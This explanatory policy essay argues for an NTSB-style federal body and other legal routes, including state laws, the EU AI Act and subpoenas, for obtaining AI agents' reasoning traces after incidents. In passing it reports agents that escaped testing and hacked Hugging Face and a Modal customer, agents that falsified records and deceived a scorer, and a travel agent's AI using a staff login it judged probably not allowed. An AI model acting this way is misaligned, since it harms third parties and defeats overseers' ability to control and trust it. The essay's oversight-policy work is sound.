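In a September 2026 article for The Guardian, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called on Congress to create a federal body that could investigate serious AI incidents with or without the developer's consent. They modeled it on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents in the United States. Current US laws on AI mostly require a developer only to tell a state that something happened, and the state may never see what the agent wrote.

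### A federal investigator for AI incidents

In the article, which Common Dreams quotes at length, the new body would have legal authority to compel documents and testimony. Its staff could examine the AI systems involved, and it could work with outside experts such as METR. It would open an investigation only on a clear trigger and limit it to that incident. It would have priority over other agencies, so that a developer didn't face several inquiries at once, and the law would protect some confidential information.

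Arnold and Llerena offer these limits as safeguards for developers, but confining an inquiry to the incident could recreate a problem METR had at OpenAI, where the same limit excluded the agents' training and their later break-ins at OpenAI itself. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022), by contrast, allows NTSB investigators to inspect correspondence of any date for the purpose of investigating an accident. A law for AI could likewise limit the purpose of an inquiry without limiting the dates of the records investigators can inspect.

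Legal powers would also help METR. If it worked as an expert for an agency that can issue subpoenas, it wouldn't need the developer's invitation, so a harsh report wouldn't put its next investigation at risk. This would help even when the developer would have agreed to the inquiry anyway.

Around 1930, American air crash investigations also depended on voluntary witnesses. The Department of Commerce, which ran them, had no subpoena power and kept its findings secret. It argued that pilots would stop talking if the public could read what they said, and one official added that publication would help dishonest lawyers. METR's worry about discouraging companies from sharing information is a modern version of the argument about pilots.

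### How the accident board works

From the moment of a reportable accident, the aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage, the flight and voice recordings and the maintenance records until the board takes or releases them. The operator must also keep its internal documents and memoranda about the accident. The board's investigators can enter the site, take records, question anyone with relevant knowledge and issue subpoenas that a federal court can enforce. The board alone decides how and when to test the evidence.

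For an AI incident, testing the evidence would include running the model again. OpenAI had encrypted the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, and an investigator with the board's powers could have required the company to restore it.

The board's interview rules are also relevant because METR has asked developers for private interviews with their staff. A witness can bring one representative, who may be a lawyer but may not argue for the interests of the witness's employer. The investigator can remove a representative who tries to do so.

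The board looks for probable causes and doesn't assign blame or liability. According to NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, the board investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year and about 60 in other kinds of transport, and tries to finish each within 12 to 24 months. It manages this partly by making airlines, manufacturers and other organisations "parties" to an investigation, which supply technical staff who work under the board's direction. The regulations bar lawyers and anyone who represents claimants or insurers from this role, and the board can remove a party that withholds information.

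Cockpit recordings are the closest thing in aviation to reasoning traces. *Title 49—Transportation* of the U.S. Code forbids the National Transportation Safety Board to release any part of a cockpit voice or video recording. But the board must publish the parts of the written transcript it considers relevant to the accident, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports. According to *Airways*, a committee with technical representatives can help prepare the transcript, but the board controls the process. The board's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2001) includes a non-disclosure agreement.

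A few people therefore hear everything, while the public reads what is relevant to the cause. Ezell and colleagues propose something similar for traces. The main difference from METR's arrangement at OpenAI is that, under a rule like the board's, the investigator would decide what to publish. For example, the investigator would judge whether the remark by the travel agency's AI agent that the login was "probably not allowed" was relevant. If it was, the investigator would have to publish it, however many other excerpts were already in the report.

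Developers would keep some protection. The board can disclose a trade secret to the public only to protect health and safety, and it normally has to let the company comment first. Under the regulations, the company gets at least ten days' notice. OpenAI could have objected to printing the full name of PHASEONE[big], but the board would have decided.

Cockpit recordings are kept from the public because they capture people talking at work, sometimes in the last minutes of their lives. Reasoning traces raise no comparable privacy concern, so the case for keeping them from the public has to rest on protecting trade secrets and the data of victims and customers, and on the risk that developers will train their models to write more presentable traces.

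Another section of the U.S. Code limits the use of this material in court. Nobody can use any part of a board report in a civil suit for damages over the accident. A party to a lawsuit usually can't obtain the recording or the unpublished parts of the transcript. A judge can make an exception after reviewing the material privately, but only if the party couldn't otherwise get a fair trial. The judge must then restrict the material's use to that case.

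A similar rule would give AI developers less reason to resist an investigation. It would also make it harder for victims to win compensation, because the investigator's report might contain the best explanation of why the agent attacked them. Congress could bar the report from victims' lawsuits but leave the original transcripts available under ordinary court rules. This would protect developers less than the cockpit rule protects airlines, but it seems reasonable when the company being sued holds nearly all the evidence.

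### How far the comparison with aircraft holds

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, has said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation the way OpenAI limited METR's, according to Fortune (2026). He is probably right, but crash investigators can also rely on a large body of shared knowledge that doesn't exist for an unreleased AI model.

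Many airlines may fly the same type of aircraft, and the regulator has approved its design. The NTSB can therefore draw its working groups from the airline, the Federal Aviation Administration, the pilots' and flight attendants' unions, and the makers of the airframe and engines. These organisations know the aircraft and often have opposing interests. If the manufacturer blames the pilots, the pilots' union knows enough to object and has a motive to do so.

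The obvious parties to an investigation of the Hugging Face attack would be OpenAI and Hugging Face. Modal might be a third, because OpenAI's agent had also compromised a Modal customer, according to a Reuters report cited in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026). Hugging Face and Modal could explain what had happened on their own systems. But only OpenAI's staff had experience with the internal research model, so nobody else could easily contradict them about how it normally behaved.

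Engineers from rival developers would be the closest equivalent to another airline's pilots. But the board can share one party's confidential information with the others, and OpenAI would surely object to Google's engineers reading its raw traces. Independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research are a better fit, though few people do this work. A government can hire such people, as the UK AI Security Institute has. When the institute investigated Mythos 5, it tested the model's reasoning in ways that METR couldn't at OpenAI.

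AI investigators have one advantage over air crash investigators because they can rerun an agent hundreds of times from the moment before it attacked, changing one thing at a time. Access to the model can make up for some of the missing shared knowledge, because a sceptic can test the developer's explanation without having spent years with the model.

It is less clear what should happen when the harmful act looks like a crime. The NTSB doesn't investigate crimes, and if a tragedy turns out to be one, the FBI or local police take the lead. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. A person who did what OpenAI's agents did would probably have broken US hacking law, as Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute pointed out to KQED, a public broadcaster in California. But hacking offences generally require intent, and prosecutors may not be able to show that any person intended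 the attack. A safety investigator that had to step aside whenever an agent broke into a computer would miss most of the known serious cases. A law would need to let the safety and criminal investigations both proceed and specify who gets the records first.

The board's usual timetable is also too slow for AI. A report two years after the Hugging Face attack would describe models that OpenAI had long since replaced. METR, by contrast, published its report nearly six weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. A new body could publish early findings while it continued investigating. The NTSB can already refer to cockpit recordings in a safety recommendation before it publishes its final report.

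### What American states require

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident." But according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law didn't oblige OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. KQED explains that the duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

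KQED published this in July, before METR reported that agents had falsified their records. That finding makes the legal position a little less clear. The law's definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception. A lawyer could argue that ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion doesn't apply to agents that deceived the scorer. OpenAI could reply that cheating on a test doesn't show a greater risk of catastrophe. The developer judges this first, and outsiders may not know there is anything to dispute.

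Even the reports California receives may contain little. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists the required contents as the nature of the incident, its date, and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. The state can pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The California Legislature told officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before doing so, and exempted the reports from the state's public records law. Independent investigators such as METR are not among the listed recipients, so they would have no right to see the report or the reasoning trace.

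The law contains one duty to keep records. A developer that redacts the safety documents it has to publish must keep the unredacted versions for five years. Those documents do not include transcripts of agents' runs.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that legislators have amended the act to align more closely with California's law. IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, says a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. If the conduct of the travel agency's agent ever qualified, "An agent used a hotel's staff login without permission" might be enough of a statement, and the developer could keep the agent's remark about permission in its own files.

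The New York law also lets members of the public report incidents, so a victim could alert the state if the developer stayed silent, but only the developer would have the agent's reasoning. Victims can't sue under the Act, which leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. The Act's rulemaking section might allow the state to ask for more detail later.

Illinois will instead require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, under SB 315, signed in July 2026. An audit could be more useful than a notice because an outsider would regularly examine the company's practices. But an auditor who arrives months after an incident may find that the developer has already deleted the transcript. Checking whether a company follows its procedures also differs from explaining one agent's behaviour.

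| Law | What it requires | Route to a raw trace |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A brief notice of a narrow class of incidents within 15 days | None through the reporting rules |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A brief notice within 72 hours | None through the reporting rules |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | The auditor, if the audit extends to individual runs |
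| European Union, AI Act | Reports of serious incidents involving the most capable models | The Commission's powers to demand information and evaluate models |

### The European Union's powers

The European Commission has the strongest powers of the authorities in the table. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, through a programming interface or other technical means, and appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

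Neither article mentions reasoning traces, but the Commission could specifically request them, and an evaluation could include resampling. The Commission would need a reason connected with the Act, such as checking whether the developer had met its obligations. It would also have to protect trade secrets, so the public might learn little about what the traces contained.

The EU AI Act goes part of the way towards requiring developers to keep traces. It requires automatic event logs for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but legislators have postponed that duty until at least December 2027. The code of practice for general-purpose models is more relevant because it asks signatories to describe in their incident reports the model outputs that led to the harm, and to keep the related records for at least five years. A raw trace is arguably one of those outputs. OpenAI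 and Anthropic have signed the code, but signing is voluntary and these duties apply only to serious incidents.

The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Next Web reported in October that it had asked both companies how they contained and tested their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these tests because of its exemption for research.

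The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies can argue that they set up laboratory tests, and that an agent's escape doesn't turn a laboratory test into a real-world trial. That seems a natural reading, since the Act uses "testing in real-world conditions" for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory. The Commission can reply that the agents attacked real organisations, and that an exemption for the laboratory shouldn't extend to what happens outside it.

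The Commission may also be able to avoid the dispute. A small share of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI distinguished from the pre-release model that most of the others used. Once a developer sells a capable model in Europe, it has to assess and reduce the model's serious risks. The Commission could then ask for transcripts of earlier tests to check whether the developer had done this properly. The argument would be weaker for a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. If the exemption protects those transcripts, the Commission will have less access to internal tests, where the most serious incidents of 2026 took place.

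A Commission investigation would also have a different purpose from an NTSB inquiry. The Commission enforces the law and can impose fines, so a developer has good reason to answer its questions narrowly. The Commission can appoint independent experts, which could help, but their findings might still be used in a case against the company.

### Bills, subpoenas and lawsuits

Several bills in Congress would create new federal duties. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report incidents within 72 hours and would set up a public register of the larger ones. One of its co-sponsors, the Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam, told the New York Times that he couldn't be sure the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented, because reporting is still voluntary. Mandatory reports would make it easier to tell whether similar attacks had happened before. Investigators could also use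 the reports to identify which transcripts to request, but they would still need a right to read those transcripts.

The Indian Express, which republished the Times story, describes the AI Kill Switch Act as a bipartisan bill to create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Officials would need good evidence to use that power well, and reasoning traces could provide some of it. A shutdown order should also require the developer to keep the model available to investigators.

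The Future Society, a nonprofit, has proposed a national database through which companies could report AI incidents to the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). The database would make patterns across companies easier to see, but if the reports were short, it would have the same weakness as the state laws. At a public discussion of the incidents, Arnold called for both mandatory reporting and the ability to investigate serious cases, according to LawAI, the institute's website.

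Congress can question AI companies without passing a new law. As Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September as chair of a subcommittee on disaster management. He sent the company 16 questions to answer by 1 October, asked for a wide range of documents, and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its own report. On the same day, the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. OpenAI responded to both inquiries by pointing to the investigation it had already published, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

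Such letters are requests, and Casar's earlier ones produced replies but no logs. A subpoena would be much harder to refuse. Congress could also subpoena METR, since a private confidentiality agreement doesn't generally excuse anyone from a congressional subpoena. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted many more passages of raw trace than the public version. But if Congress obtained that report from METR, other developers might hesitate to give METR access. Congress would do better to subpoena OpenAI, which has the complete transcripts.

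Congressional committees have no rule like the one that limits the release of cockpit recordings. They can decide for themselves what to publish, and their members may be more interested in an embarrassing sentence from a reasoning trace than in a careful explanation of it. This makes Congress a poor choice for routine investigations, but it isn't a reason to rule out a subpoena, because committees can hire experts and read material in confidence.

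State attorneys general may also have the power to demand documents. Arnold and Llerena write that several had expressed interest in the Hugging Face attack. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), Alabama opened an official investigation.

Lawsuits are a slower way to get access. Each side in a US civil case can demand relevant documents from the other, and a company that expects to be sued must preserve them. In the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company in 2025 to preserve ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The orders covered conversations with users, not raw traces, but they make it hard to argue that such records are too numerous or too sensitive for a court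 to handle.

The class action over the Hugging Face attack could lead to a similar order for the agents' transcripts. Only the two sides' lawyers and paid experts would then read them, and the court would probably bar them from publishing anything. If the case settled, the transcripts might never become public. A lawsuit may help victims, but it is an unreliable way to find out why an agent acted as it did.

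### Objections to compulsion

According to *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database*, sceptics of a national reporting system warn that broad requirements could raise compliance costs and the risk of lawsuits. Cost is a weak objection to investigating the largest developers. METR used about $400,000 of model time at OpenAI, which is very little for a company with tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue. The same bill could ruin a small firm. The government could pay for investigations, or charge all large developers a fee, so that investigators wouldn't depend on the company they were examining.

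Lawsuits are a more serious concern. A trace in which an agent acknowledges that it is breaking the rules would be powerful evidence in front of a jury, even if the trace doesn't reliably show why the agent acted. A developer might respond by keeping fewer records. An article in the National Law Review already recommends that AI companies carry out risk assessments under legal privilege before a subpoena or public controversy arrives. But it also recommends procedures for preserving documents, so legal advice doesn't always favour secrecy.

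Aviation partly addresses this problem. A company that becomes a party to an NTSB investigation agrees to tell the board about any internal review prompted by the accident and to hand over the findings. It must identify any privileged content, and the board then decides whether the investigation requires making the information public. An AI developer with a similar duty would gain less by assigning its internal review to lawyers.

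A government archive would be another place traces could leak from. It would also need different confidentiality rules from the NTSB's, which require a company to mark confidential information on every page where it appears. If OpenAI's 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens, they would fill nearly four million pages. OpenAI couldn't check these by hand, and using software to mark everything confidential would make the rule useless. A more practical rule would treat the whole set as confidential, then let the developer object to the passages the investigator wanted to publish.

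The strongest objection for now may be that, as Arnold and Llerena acknowledge, no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate these incidents. An agency with subpoena power but no competent staff could collect millions of pages and accept the developer's explanation of them. But the agency could hire METR or similar groups while it built up its own staff, as the proposal suggests. It would make sense to start with a few serious cases a year.

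Lawmakers could also write rules that soon become obsolete. California's definition of a critical safety incident, written in 2025, did not cover the best-known AI incident of the following year. A law that required developers to preserve a "chain of thought" could also become outdated if models come to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against a general power to demand whatever records of an agent's run exist, since that power could remain useful as the technology changes.

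A legal power to compel access might also make developers' staff less forthcoming than OpenAI's researchers were with METR. But the NTSB relies heavily on help from airlines and manufacturers even though it can subpoena them. Investigators with that power can still ask for voluntary cooperation first.

### Duties short of full access

A duty to preserve records would be the easiest part to introduce, because nobody outside the company would have to read them until there was a reason to. The duty would need to cover the complete transcript, the exact version of the model, and the settings and instructions it ran with. Investigators would need the model to test the agent's explanation rather than just read it.

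Developers should keep all agents' transcripts for a minimum period, and for longer once somebody reports a problem. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight in January 2024, investigators found that the cockpit recorder had taped over the event, because it kept only two hours of sound and nobody had stopped it in time. AI incidents can go unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August, so a duty to keep transcripts that began only when the developer noticed harm could have begun seven months late.

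Fortune asked why OpenAI had failed to preserve about 10% of the agents' activity logs. A duty to preserve records after an incident wouldn't have saved all the missing entries, because resets had erased some while the agents were still running. To prevent such losses, the law would have to set a standard for how developers record their agents' activity, as aviation rules do for flight recorders.

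Minimum retention would be harder to apply to customers' runs. Some businesses choose a developer because it promises to keep nothing, and their transcripts may contain medical or legal secrets. One compromise would be to make the customer keep the record and prevent its deletion after an incident. A developer that wanted to hide the raw trace from the customer would have to encrypt it. Internal tests don't raise this problem, and they produced the most serious incidents of 2026, so a preservation duty could reasonably start with them.

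Lawmakers could also match access to the severity of the incident. The travel agency's agent used one stolen login to download 31 hotel rates. In that case, the developer might only need to keep the transcript and file a short notice. An attack by 700 agents on another company's production systems would justify full access to the transcripts, the model and the relevant training records. For cases in between, one outside expert might read the raw trace in confidence and recommend whether to investigate further.

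Damage alone would be a poor measure of severity. An agent may break out of its test environment and harm nobody, yet reveal a serious fault. Its trace may also change how serious the incident looks, as happened when Anthropic re-examined the Mythos 5 run. If developers graded their own incidents, the cases they misunderstood might receive the least outside attention. An investigator could check for this by reading the traces from a random sample of incidents the developer classed as minor.

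The law could give investigators a right to read all the traces in a secure reading room, which would address the risk of leaks by keeping the traces on the developer's premises. Given METR's experience at OpenAI, the law should also let investigators return until they have finished writing, and require the developer to supply enough computing power for them to search the transcripts and rerun the model.
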